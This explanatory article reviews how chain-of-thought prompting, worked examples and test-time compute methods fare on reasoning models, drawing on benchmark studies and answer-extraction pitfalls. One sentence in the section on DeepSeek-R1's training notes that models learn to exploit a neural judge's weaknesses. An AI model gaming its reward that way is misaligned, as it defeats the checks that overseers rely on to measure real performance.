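# Prompting methods from before reasoning models: what still works, and how to test it

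## How reasoning moved from the prompt into the model

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. In 2022 researchers found that such a model solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt led it to write out intermediate steps before its answer. This technique is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it can use either an instruction or examples. Over the next two years researchers developed related methods, including taking a vote over several reasoned answers, asking the model to criticise its own work, and searching through partial solutions. All of these methods were developed for models that answered immediately unless the prompt told them to reason.

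Developers now train leading models to write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, whether or not the user asks for one. These are usually called reasoning models. A non-reasoning model lacks that training or runs with its reasoning mode switched off. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for software developers, still teaches the older method of putting examples in a prompt, but warns that reasoning models might need different prompts from other models. Experiments can show which of the older methods still help.

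### Why written steps help

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces often about as long as a short word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, so what the model has already written becomes input to what it writes next.

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) uses a school problem to show what language models were once bad at: Annie cuts a pie into twelve pieces and eats a third of them, so how many remain? A model that answers immediately has to compute "8" in a single round. If it first writes that a third of twelve is four, that result becomes part of its input, and the next round only has to do the subtraction. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses a fixed number of layers in each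 round, which limits how many dependent steps fit into one round. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that writing out a chain of intermediate steps lets transformers of bounded depth solve problems they otherwise could not.

Mistakes carry forward in the same way, since a wrong intermediate result also becomes input. The program usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so a second run on the same prompt can produce different intermediate steps and a different answer.

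### From prompting to sampling to training

The history falls roughly into three stages. In the first, the reasoning came from the prompt. Jason Wei and colleagues put a few solved problems, with the working written out, before a new one (a few-shot prompt). Takeshi Kojima and colleagues used no solved examples (a zero-shot prompt) and added the line "Let's think step by step". Neither technique changes the model. Plaat and colleagues explain that examples in a prompt leave the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, unchanged. The effect lasted only as long as the prompt, and according to Ku it remained sensitive to the prompt's wording.

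In the second stage, from 2022 to 2024, methods used extra computation to improve accuracy. Self-consistency samples several reasoned answers to one question and returns the most frequent. In tree of thoughts, an outside program controls the process and prompts the model to propose partial solutions, rate them and extend the promising ones. Other systems added a verifier, which is a program or model that checks or scores a candidate answer. These methods all use test-time compute, which is computation done while a model answers a question rather than while its developer trains it. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that this computation typically leaves no lasting change in the model.

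In the third stage, developers trained reasoning into the model's parameters. This stage began publicly with OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, followed in January 2025. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, described o1 as applying the "let's think step by step" idea in both training and use.

The stages overlap. STaR, a forerunner of later methods for training reasoning models, appeared in 2022, while prompting was still new. It had a model generate chains of reasoning, trained it on those that ended in a correct answer, and repeated the cycle.

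### How a model learns to reason

OpenAI trained o1 by applying reinforcement learning (training by reward) to the model's chain of thought, but its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) only outlines the method. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a complete procedure. The simplest version of that procedure used no human-written solutions and produced an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

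Training started with an ordinary pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and a collection of problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. A fixed template introduced each problem by describing an assistant that first thinks and then answers, with tags around each part. This template closely resembled a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt.

For each problem, the model then wrote 16 solutions, which varied because of random sampling, so some reached the right answer and others did not. A rule-based program scored them. For mathematics, it compared the final answer, which the model had to put in a set place, with the known answer. For programming, it ran the code on test cases. Solutions that kept to the tags earned a second reward of equal weight. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek-AI did not use a neural network as the judge here because, in large-scale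 training, models learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses.

Next came the comparison within the group. Each solution received an "advantage", which says how much better it did than its siblings:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose all 16 solutions keep to the format and 4 of them are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the useful problems are those it solves some of the time.

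Finally, the training algorithm adjusted the parameters to make the tokens of above-average solutions more probable and those of below-average solutions less probable. It kept the changes small by limiting how much an update could gain from shifting any token's probability further, and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 such steps, each on a batch of 32 problems.

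Pass@1 is the share of questions a model gets right when it gives one answer to each. Researchers often average it over repeated runs because the result of a single run depends on luck. On the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The prompt template stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from changes in the model rather than better wording.

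The chains also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although training did not reward length. The model began to recheck its steps and try alternatives, and at one point in training it started using the word "wait" far more often. The length limit did affect the growth, since both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek-AI doubled the limit at step 8,200. OpenAI reports similar behaviour in o1, which learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one fails. Prompt writers used to request these behaviours in the prompt.

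DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly outside reasoning tasks. DeepSeek-AI therefore began DeepSeek-R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and later added a round of training on general tasks, using models trained to score helpfulness and harmlessness. Training a small model to imitate a large model's chains takes less compute, but it transfers the form of reasoning more readily than the quality. On a US law school admission test of 77 questions, Ku measured 98.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.8% for a small model trained on its chains, although the small model wrote out its thinking in the same style.

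### One longer chain or several

A model can use test-time compute in two basic ways. Sequential compute extends a single line of work, either through a longer chain or by having the model criticise and revise a draft. Parallel compute produces several separate chains, and some rule then picks one answer or assembles one from them. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares current models using this distinction.

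OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 with one chain per problem, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's non-reasoning model at the time. Taking a vote over 64 chains raised o1's score to 83.3%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 chains raised it to about 93%. Sampling many chains therefore still helped a model trained to write one good long chain, at least for o1 on that exam and with 64 or 1,000 times as many samples.

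Parallel compute helps only if at least one chain reaches the right answer and the selection rule picks it. Yang and colleagues write final accuracy as the product of those two probabilities. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For *p* = 0.5, four attempts give 94%. For *p* = 0.01, they give 4%, and it takes 69 attempts to reach even odds. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes how, once the easy problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more compute. A correct answer that appears only once in 69 attempts will usually lose a vote, so the extra chains are wasted without a reliable verifier.

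A single chain needs no selection rule, and it can build on its earlier steps. Its weakness comes from being written token by token. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, point out that a chain that starts from a misconception can recover only by revising itself, because there is no competing attempt to use instead. Making a chain longer does not always help either. Early work lengthened chains artificially, and *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more recent analyses have questioned the benefit.

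Tree of thoughts fits neither description neatly. Hariri and colleagues picture all the texts a model could write as a tree, with the prompt at the root and finished answers at the leaves. A long chain follows one path, and self-consistency compares several leaves. A search such as tree of thoughts evaluates unfinished paths and selects which ones to continue, so it can drop a bad start without completing it.

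### Thinking budgets

Thinking tokens are the tokens in a reasoning model's chain of thought. Users often see only a summary of them, or nothing. According to OpenAI's current documentation, a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, and OpenAI bills them as output even though the user cannot read them. A thinking budget is any limit or setting that controls how many thinking tokens a model may use.

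At first, developers using Anthropic's earlier Claude models could set a maximum number of thinking tokens. According to *Adaptive thinking*, in the documentation for Amazon's cloud service AWS, that option is deprecated on Claude Opus 4.6 and rejected by later models. An effort level has replaced it. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists five levels, from "low" to "max", and describes them as soft guidance. The model adjusts the amount of thinking to each request and may skip it on a simple one. OpenAI's scale can run from "none" to "max", but each model accepts only some of the values. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar setting for its Gemini 3 models, mostly "low", "medium" and "high". Some current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, do not let the user switch thinking off.

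Thinking counts towards a hard cap on total output, which is separate from the effort setting. If the model reaches the cap while thinking, the user still pays for the thinking and may receive no answer. OpenAI suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying these models. An evaluator who keeps a cap chosen for short direct answers can record a failure when the model only ran out of tokens.

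Prompts can still have some effect on how much a model thinks. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to requests that need more thought. Prompting for less thinking works less well. In Anthropic's tests, a line asking for a direct answer did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking when effort was set to medium or above.

### What is left for the older methods

Each of the older methods gave a non-reasoning model something it lacked. Set against what training now provides, they look like this:

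| Method | What it gave a non-reasoning model | Where the compute goes | What a reasoning model already does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | Steps before the answer | One longer chain | Writes the steps unasked |
| Worked examples | Steps to imitate; the task's format and conventions | A longer prompt, then one chain | Writes its own steps, but cannot know unstated conventions |
| Prescribed plans and self-checks | An order of work; a second look | One chain, or a draft and its revision | Often plans and checks within the chain |
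| Self-consistency | Several attempts and a vote | Parallel chains | Tries alternatives, but inside one chain |
| Tree of thoughts | Branching and pruning by an outside program | Search over partial solutions | Backtracks, with no outside program in control |

The bare instruction to reason may now add very little if training already supplies what the instruction once did. Ku tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 law school admission questions using three prompts, ranging from a bare question to an expert role with prescribed steps. Each model's scores stayed within two percentage points across the prompts. However, both models scored near 98%, which left almost no room for a prompt to help.

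A prompting method can also do harm. DeepSeek-AI left human solutions out of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might keep a model from finding better ones. If so, a prompt that prescribes the steps could limit a reasoning model in the same way, though the training results alone are not enough to establish whether it does. Voting across separate attempts is more likely to remain useful, because a longer chain of reasoning is no substitute for a fresh attempt. Each step in a chain has the earlier steps, including any errors, in its input.

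## Telling a reasoning model to think step by step

The shortest of the older methods is the sentence "Let's think step by step". *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as part of zero-shot chain-of-thought, a method that calls the model twice. In the first call, a program wrote the question after "Q:" and the sentence after "A:", so the model had to continue from the start of a step-by-step answer. In the second, the program sent back the question, the sentence and the model's reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completed the phrase, and the program kept the first piece of text in the right format, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375.

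Kojima and colleagues used a second call because a bare instruction, unlike solved examples, doesn't show the model where to put its answer, so the answer can turn up anywhere in a page of free text. For the comparison without reasoning, they skipped the first call and went straight to the closing phrase.

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. It rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school word problems that many later studies also use. The sentence made little difference on two sets of problems that need no multi-step calculation. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, and the model often named several options when it could not narrow them to one.

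Some of the original figures depended on the closing phrase. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answers scored 12.7% with a phrase tailored to the format and 54.3% with a plain "The answer is". The step-by-step instruction seemed to raise the score by 42 points with the tailored phrase, but lowered it by two with the plain one.

The wording of the sentence also mattered a lot. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 versions on MultiArith. The nine that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% ("The answer is after the proof") and 78.7% ("Let's think step by step"). The other seven, including "Abrakadabra!" and "Don't think. Just feel.", scored near or below the plain prompt's 17.7%.

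### Why written steps raised accuracy

If only so many dependent steps fit into one pass through the network, direct answers should get worse as problems need more of them. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, looked for this limit in three non-reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one condition the prompt asked for a direct answer and the program stopped the model after 32 tokens on most tests, which leaves almost no room for working. In the other the model could write up to 2,048 tokens. Kurtulush then sorted the GSM8K problems by the number of calculation steps they need. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B:

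| Calculation steps | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Only 14 problems fall in the last row. MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, showed the same pattern with more problems in the deepest group. As the problems got deeper, accuracy fell from 45.5% to 15.4% for direct answers but stayed between 82% and 89% for reasoned answers. The gap remained when Kurtulush reran the GSM8K test with new names and numbers in the problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain it.

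There is a theorem behind this idea, which Chen and colleagues proved in 2024. A transformer with *L* layers cannot apply *L* functions one after another in a single pass if

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

Here *H* is the number of attention heads in each layer (the units that move information between positions in the text), *d* is the size of each head, *p* is the number of bits in each stored number and *n* is the length of the prompt. The left side measures how much information a layer can pass along. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the left side is 57,344, and solving for *n* shows that the guarantee only starts to apply at prompts of about 10^(10^34) tokens. The theorem therefore establishes a bottleneck in principle but cannot predict what happens on a word problem of a hundred tokens.

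The evidence at that scale is the table, which is itself ambiguous. A model that writes out its steps can store intermediate results in them, but it also does far more computation, and Kurtulush notes that the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

Chain-of-thought prompting did little on the many tasks that do not contain long chains of dependent steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. The method added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories together, average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's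 output.

Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of the reasoning helped. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, which for mathematics was a short Python program. In one version the model then stated the result at once, in another it worked through the plan in writing, and in a third a separate program ran the plan. Most of the gain came from working through the plan, and having a program run it was usually better still. This fits the serial-steps explanation, since the written chain mostly helped models keep track of intermediate results.

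### Models that write their steps anyway

If "Let's think step by step" works by getting a model to write its steps, it should do little for a model that already writes them. This pattern appeared even in models that weren't reasoning models. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models GSM8K problems without asking for a short answer, then added the sentence to the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, which sometimes states an answer before justifying it, gained 14.1 points. Qwen2.5-7B and Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, gained 2.3 points each.

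Kurtulush tested the same Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of problems and measured a gain of 68 points. The two results are compatible because the model scored about 91% with written reasoning in both experiments, and only its direct-answer scores differed. Those were 23% when the program stopped it after 32 tokens and 89% when its output was unrestricted. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that the gain similarly depended on the direct answers across many more models.

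Even on difficult problems, telling a model to think step by step does not necessarily produce the large gains it once did. *QuantumBench* (2025), a benchmark of problems in quantum science, tested the instruction on ten non-reasoning models. Many improved, but generally not by much, and each answer cost more.

### Eight prompts under one protocol

The most direct test of the instruction on reasoning models is *ReasonLab*, by Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) at IBM. They note that published gains are hard to compare because each technique comes with its own models, wording and rule for extracting the answer, so they varied the prompt and kept everything else fixed. They tested eight techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets, with about 4,300 questions on subjects including medicine, physics, mathematics and industrial sensors. The study scored 480,927 answers across 27 configurations, each a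 model with a particular reasoning setting.

Preet and colleagues ran all eight prompts on twelve of the configurations. Eight of these ran without reasoning, among them Llama-3.3-70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large. The other four were open-weight reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and two Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. Within each group, they compared the prompts on the same models and questions. The direct prompt, which asked only for the letter of the answer, averaged 48.27% in the non-reasoning group and 70.84% in the reasoning group. The table gives each technique's difference from that score in percentage points.

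| Technique | What the prompt asks for | Without reasoning | With reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-analogical | Invent and solve three similar problems, then answer | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Plan-and-solve | Gather information, make a plan, answer step by step | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Chain-of-thought | "Let me think step by step" | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Expert | The same, "as a reliability engineer" | +4.25 | −0.50 |
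| Inductive | Step-by-step inductive reasoning | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Self-generate | Write a background document, then answer from it | −1.09 | −2.95 |
| Prompt-repeat | The direct prompt, several times over | −1.15 | −0.39 |

Without reasoning, all five prompts that ask for reasoning beat the direct prompt (*p* < 10⁻⁶ for each). Their scores are too close to show which of the five is best. The best and worst are only 0.77 points apart, whereas the encouraging sentences that Kojima and colleagues tried in 2022 differed by up to 33 points. The two prompts that do not ask for reasoning scored about a point below the direct prompt, a difference small enough that it may be due to chance.

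With reasoning on, the five gains disappeared. Self-generate clearly lowered scores, but no other technique differed from the direct prompt by more than 0.51 points, and none of those differences was statistically significant. The average score was 70.84%, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the lack of gains.

The rule for extracting answers mattered. Every prompt asked for the answer in a small block of structured text, and the program always took the last such block in the output. The self-analogical prompt makes a model write four blocks, one for each of three invented problems and one for the real question. Preet and colleagues calculated that taking the first block instead would have cut this prompt's score without reasoning from 52.96% to 22.50%, moving it from the best in that group to by far the worst.

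### Do all the triggers do one thing?

Preet and colleagues suggest that the five successful prompts all work by getting the model to write a derivation before answering, and that the details of the prompt add little beyond that. This would explain why a short phrase helps about as much as an elaborate request for three invented problems, and why repeating the question, which lengthens the prompt without asking for reasoning, doesn't help. A reasoning model already writes a derivation, so it doesn't need a prompt to make it do so.

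Similar averages do not prove a shared mechanism, as the researchers acknowledge. To find out why a trigger adds four points rather than two, someone would have to intervene in the reasoning itself. The two groups also contain different models, so the gain might have vanished because the second group reasons, or because its models differ in training, size and age. Running one model with reasoning on and off would be a cleaner test. Qwen3-8B allows this, but Preet and colleagues ran it only with reasoning on. A shared mechanism is still the simplest explanation, because it also fits the small gains that Pushkin and colleagues measured on models that already write their steps.

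In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with thinking disabled or, for Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest setting. A separate model judged whether the text before each answer contained an inference. When the prompt had no added instruction, the judge found one in about 5% of answers to yes-or-no questions, 46% of answers to multiple-choice questions and nearly all answers to open-ended mathematics problems. Adding "Think step by step" often brought visible reasoning back towards the level seen with thinking on, even for yes-or-no questions, though the mathematics problems left little room for an increase.

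The main exception was GPT-5.4, which mostly kept giving bare answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions despite the instruction. The instruction therefore does not reliably produce step-by-step reasoning on every model, even when the built-in reasoning is off. Lei and colleagues measured how often reasoning appears, and its appearance does not guarantee a better answer.

### How far the result reaches

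The IBM study used only multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to essays, long programs or tasks where a model uses tools. Each model also answered each question only once, at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the program chooses each token, and at 0 the program always takes the most probable one.

Alibaba's Qwen team advises against this setting for Qwen3 in thinking mode. It recommends a temperature of 0.6 and warns that always taking the most probable token can lead to worse answers and "endless repetitions". The team repeats the warning on the download page for Qwen3-8B, one of the four reasoning models in the comparison. Every prompt ran at the same temperature, so the setting did not obviously favour any of them. But a chain that loops until it hits the output limit will usually count as wrong under any prompt, and enough of those could hide a small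 effect. Each question was also answered only once, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary from run to run.

A more serious limitation is the choice of models. The study included GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet, but on these models only the direct prompt had broad enough coverage for its results to be usable. Preet and colleagues explain that they could not hold the vendors' serving settings fixed across techniques. They used these models mainly to compare reasoning budgets. The finding that the instruction adds nothing to a reasoning model therefore rests on four open-weight models from two developers.

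Two other studies don't show what the instruction to think step by step does to a current flagship model that is already reasoning. Ku tried different prompts on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but both models scored too close to perfect for a gain to show. Lei and colleagues included newer commercial models but gave them the instruction only with thinking off.

The one-mechanism explanation suggests a case where an instruction might still help. If a model that sets its own amount of thinking, as Anthropic's do, mistakes a hard question for an easy one, a prompt that makes it reason would serve the same purpose as in 2022. The four models in the IBM comparison all ran at a medium reasoning setting, so the result provides little evidence about this case.

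### Unnecessary, or harmful?

OpenAI says in *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for models such as o3 and o4-mini, that telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" is "unnecessary" and "can sometimes hinder" performance. OpenAI gives no data for either claim.

The IBM results support the first claim, at least for multiple-choice questions and the four models tested, but offer little support for the second. With reasoning on, the plain step-by-step instruction scored 0.14 points below the direct prompt on average. Across the 40 combinations of model and dataset, it did better in 21, worse in 16 and the same in 3.

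The reported *p*-value of 0.76 implies a 95% interval for the average effect from roughly 1.1 points worse to 0.8 points better. That rules out a gain near the four points seen without reasoning and a large average loss on these models, though a loss of one point remains possible. The interval treats the 40 comparisons as independent although they come from only four models, so the uncertainty about any other reasoning model is greater.

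A prompt can harm a reasoning model. Self-generate lost 2.95 points on average and did worse than the direct prompt in 29 of the 40 comparisons. But this technique puts a document written by the model before the question, and the model then answers from that document, including any errors in it. A plain request to think adds no such material, so the loss is not evidence for OpenAI's warning.

The instruction itself has lowered scores in non-reasoning models. In Kurtulush's experiments, asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason before writing code cut its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 74.4% to 45.7%. The same change raised the score of the larger Qwen2.5-32B from 62.2% to 85.4%. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop, but the results show that an effect can reverse between two models of the same family, which an average over several models would hide. OpenAI's "sometimes" could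 likewise be true for particular tasks, and a developer who suspects this would have to compare prompts with and without the instruction on the task.

Removing "think step by step" from an old prompt is unlikely to reduce accuracy much if the model reasons by default. If reasoning is off and the task takes several dependent steps, the instruction is still worth keeping, and there is little evidence that a more elaborate version would work better. Ariel and colleagues report that flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so this second case is becoming less common among the strongest models.

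## Showing a reasoning model worked examples

A worked example gives a model more information than an instruction to think step by step, because it shows what the questions look like, how to work through one, and what form the answer should take. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues put eight solved arithmetic problems before each GSM8K question, and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got 56.9% right. It got 17.9% when the examples gave only the answers. Both prompts contained examples, so the 39-point difference came from showing the working.

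A reasoning model writes out its working unasked, but it may still need the other things that examples convey.

### What an example can convey

Worked examples can show a model what format to answer in. Kojima and colleagues put worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, in front of arithmetic problems. The examples helped substantially when the arithmetic test was also multiple-choice, and much less when it asked for a plain number. They concluded that models mostly use examples to infer the repeated format, not the task. On both kinds of test, "Let's think step by step" with no examples did better than the CommonsenseQA examples.

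Examples can also define the task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), the right answer was the word two steps to the right on a graph of fruit words. The added instruction only told the models to complete the pattern with one of the allowed words. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy after 32 examples, with reasoning off and its reply limited to 16 tokens. More thinking can't fully replace such examples, because without them, a model that hasn't been told the rule has to guess it.

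A style of reasoning seems harder to teach through examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave non-reasoning Qwen2.5 models solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 as examples. These generally worked better than textbook-style solutions, but they rarely beat a prompt with no examples, and the models did not learn to check their own work as DeepSeek-R1 does.

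### Two early warnings

*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI's paper on its own reasoning model, warns that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends that users describe the problem directly and specify the output format. The paper gives no scores to support the warning and does not say which tasks or how many examples it is based on. An appendix makes the weaker claim that worked examples "may hurt".

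DeepSeek-AI acted on the warning by removing the examples from three benchmark prompts that normally include them. It still reported a score with three examples on DROP, a reading test, where DeepSeek-R1's 92.2 was the highest of the six models compared. There is no DROP score without examples for comparison, so this result doesn't contradict the warning, but the model clearly still performed well with three examples.

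*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) compares o1-preview, an early version of the reasoning model o1, with GPT-4 using the team's earlier method, Medprompt. Medprompt showed GPT-4 solved questions similar to the new one, with reasoning GPT-4 had written, and took a vote over several answers. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt, and o1-preview scored 96.0% without any examples.

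Adding five examples to the prompt clearly lowered o1-preview's average MedQA score over three runs. On the other medical tests, the effect was inconsistent and on average negative. A more detailed task description helped slightly, so the model could still benefit from instructions. Nori and colleagues suspect that faulty questions in MedQA limit the highest possible score and that o1-preview is already close to it. That limit could hide a gain from examples, but it can't explain the lower score. The prompt introduced the examples as questions "with answers", so they probably showed little reasoning, and the result may not apply to fully worked solutions.

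### Ten points lost on school arithmetic

Pushkin and colleagues ran a more detailed experiment on the three small models described earlier. They put between one and sixteen randomly chosen GSM8K training problems, with the dataset's own solutions, before each test question. In a second condition, they had each model solve the training problems itself and used the solutions that reached the right answer as examples. Each score averages ten runs with different random seeds. The ranges below cover all the numbers of examples tested and, for dataset examples, prompts with and without an instruction about the answer format.

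| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Dataset examples | 72.0–74.2% | 81.3–87.6% | 78.0–80.3% |
| The model's own solutions | 81.6–83.6% | 89.4–89.6% | 72.8–77.7% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Own solutions, written after that sentence | 84.8–85.5% | 91.1–91.6% | 81.1–84.4% |

Mathstral, the model tuned for mathematics, scored about ten points lower when shown examples from the dataset. The entire drop came with the first example. Without the format instruction, Mathstral scored 72.2% with one example and 72.3% with sixteen. With examples that used its own solutions, its score fell by at most 2.2 points. Something about the dataset's solutions must therefore matter, since the presence of examples alone doesn't explain the loss.

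Qwen's loss is less certain. Pushkin and colleagues write that it scored no more than 83.4% with dataset examples, but their results table lists 87.6%, only one point below its score without examples. Llama gained more than ten points from dataset examples, although the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised its score slightly more.

Mistral AI, which developed Mathstral, had reported a score of 77.1% on GSM8K, but the model scored 83.8% when given only the problem. Pushkin and colleagues warn that few-shot testing can make a model look weaker than it is, which can make any new method compared with that score look better.

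These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none had the long reasoning training behind o1 or DeepSeek-R1. Mathstral writes a page of orderly steps, while reasoning models can write thousands of thinking tokens. The result suggests that current reasoning models might also do worse, but it does not show that they would lose ten points.

### When the program misses the answer

With one dataset example, Qwen scored either 3.0% or 86.9% on the same solutions, depending on how the program extracted its answers. One method searched the output for four hash signs followed by a number, which is how GSM8K's own solutions end. The other asked the model to return only its final answer as a number.

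| Dataset examples | Accuracy, hash-sign rule | Outputs with no valid answer under the rule | Accuracy, follow-up request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 84.5% |

The rule's scores overstate how much Qwen learned from extra examples. It learned to write the hash signs, but its accuracy on the problems fell slightly. With only one example, adding an instruction about the format raised the score under the rule from 3.0% to 83.3%.

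Following an unfamiliar format may make Qwen slightly worse at the arithmetic. When Pushkin and colleagues used the follow-up request, Qwen's one-example score was 86.9% without the format instruction and 83.4% with it. Mathstral showed no such drop.

Cheng and colleagues found an error in answer extraction that favoured prompts with examples. OpenCompass, an open-source evaluation framework, took the last number in the output as the answer to a GSM8K problem, although the prompt instructed models to put the answer in a box. Prompts with examples scored higher because the examples led models to finish in a way the program could read. Some of this benefit remained when they replaced everything in the examples except the closing phrase "So the answer is ..." with "xxx". Once they corrected the program to read the box, the prompt without examples did best.

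### Guidance and distraction

Pushkin and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples guide a model towards writing out its steps, but they also make it adapt to someone else's style, follow a format, and handle text about unrelated problems. The guidance outweighs the distraction for a model that would otherwise answer immediately, while a model that already writes good steps gets little guidance and is just as distracted.

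This fits Llama's gain and Mathstral's loss. It also fits tests by Cheng and colleagues, in which examples improved reasoning in older or weaker models such as Llama-2-7B but generally not in stronger ones.

Cheng and colleagues propose a different explanation for the stronger models, that they mostly ignore the examples. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", or shuffling all the words, usually had little effect on accuracy. The models also gave the examples low attention scores, which indicate how heavily a model weights each part of the text.

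A model that ignored the examples would score about the same with or without them, but Mathstral scored ten points lower with them. Cheng and colleagues' own error counts also show that examples change a model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. Nearly equal averages can therefore hide many changed answers. These changes don't show that the model learned anything from the examples, because small changes to a prompt can alter many answers by chance.

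A model can also follow correct examples too closely. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 examples of sentences labelled positive or negative. They edited the examples with phrases such as "I can't say" and changed the labels to match, so every example was still correct. When all the examples were of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 98.9% to 66.0%, compared with 98.2% with no examples. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated facts reduced it only to 95.1%, so the model seems to have picked up a misleading pattern rather than been distracted by irrelevant text. Accuracy barely changed for the largest recent models in the study, and Qwen3.5-27B still scored 99.4%.

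*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to explain by style. It tested three models of roughly 8 billion parameters on MATH500, a selection from the MATH test. Before each problem, each model's prompt included three of that model's own successful solutions, which should have been nearly harmless if an unfamiliar style causes the damage. Compared with a plain step-by-step prompt, Qwen3-8B fell from 83.2% to 79.8% and Ministral-3-8B from 87.5% to 68.1%. Gemma-4-E4B rose from 67.7% to 77.9%, possibly because it often failed to put its answer in the required box and the examples helped correct this.

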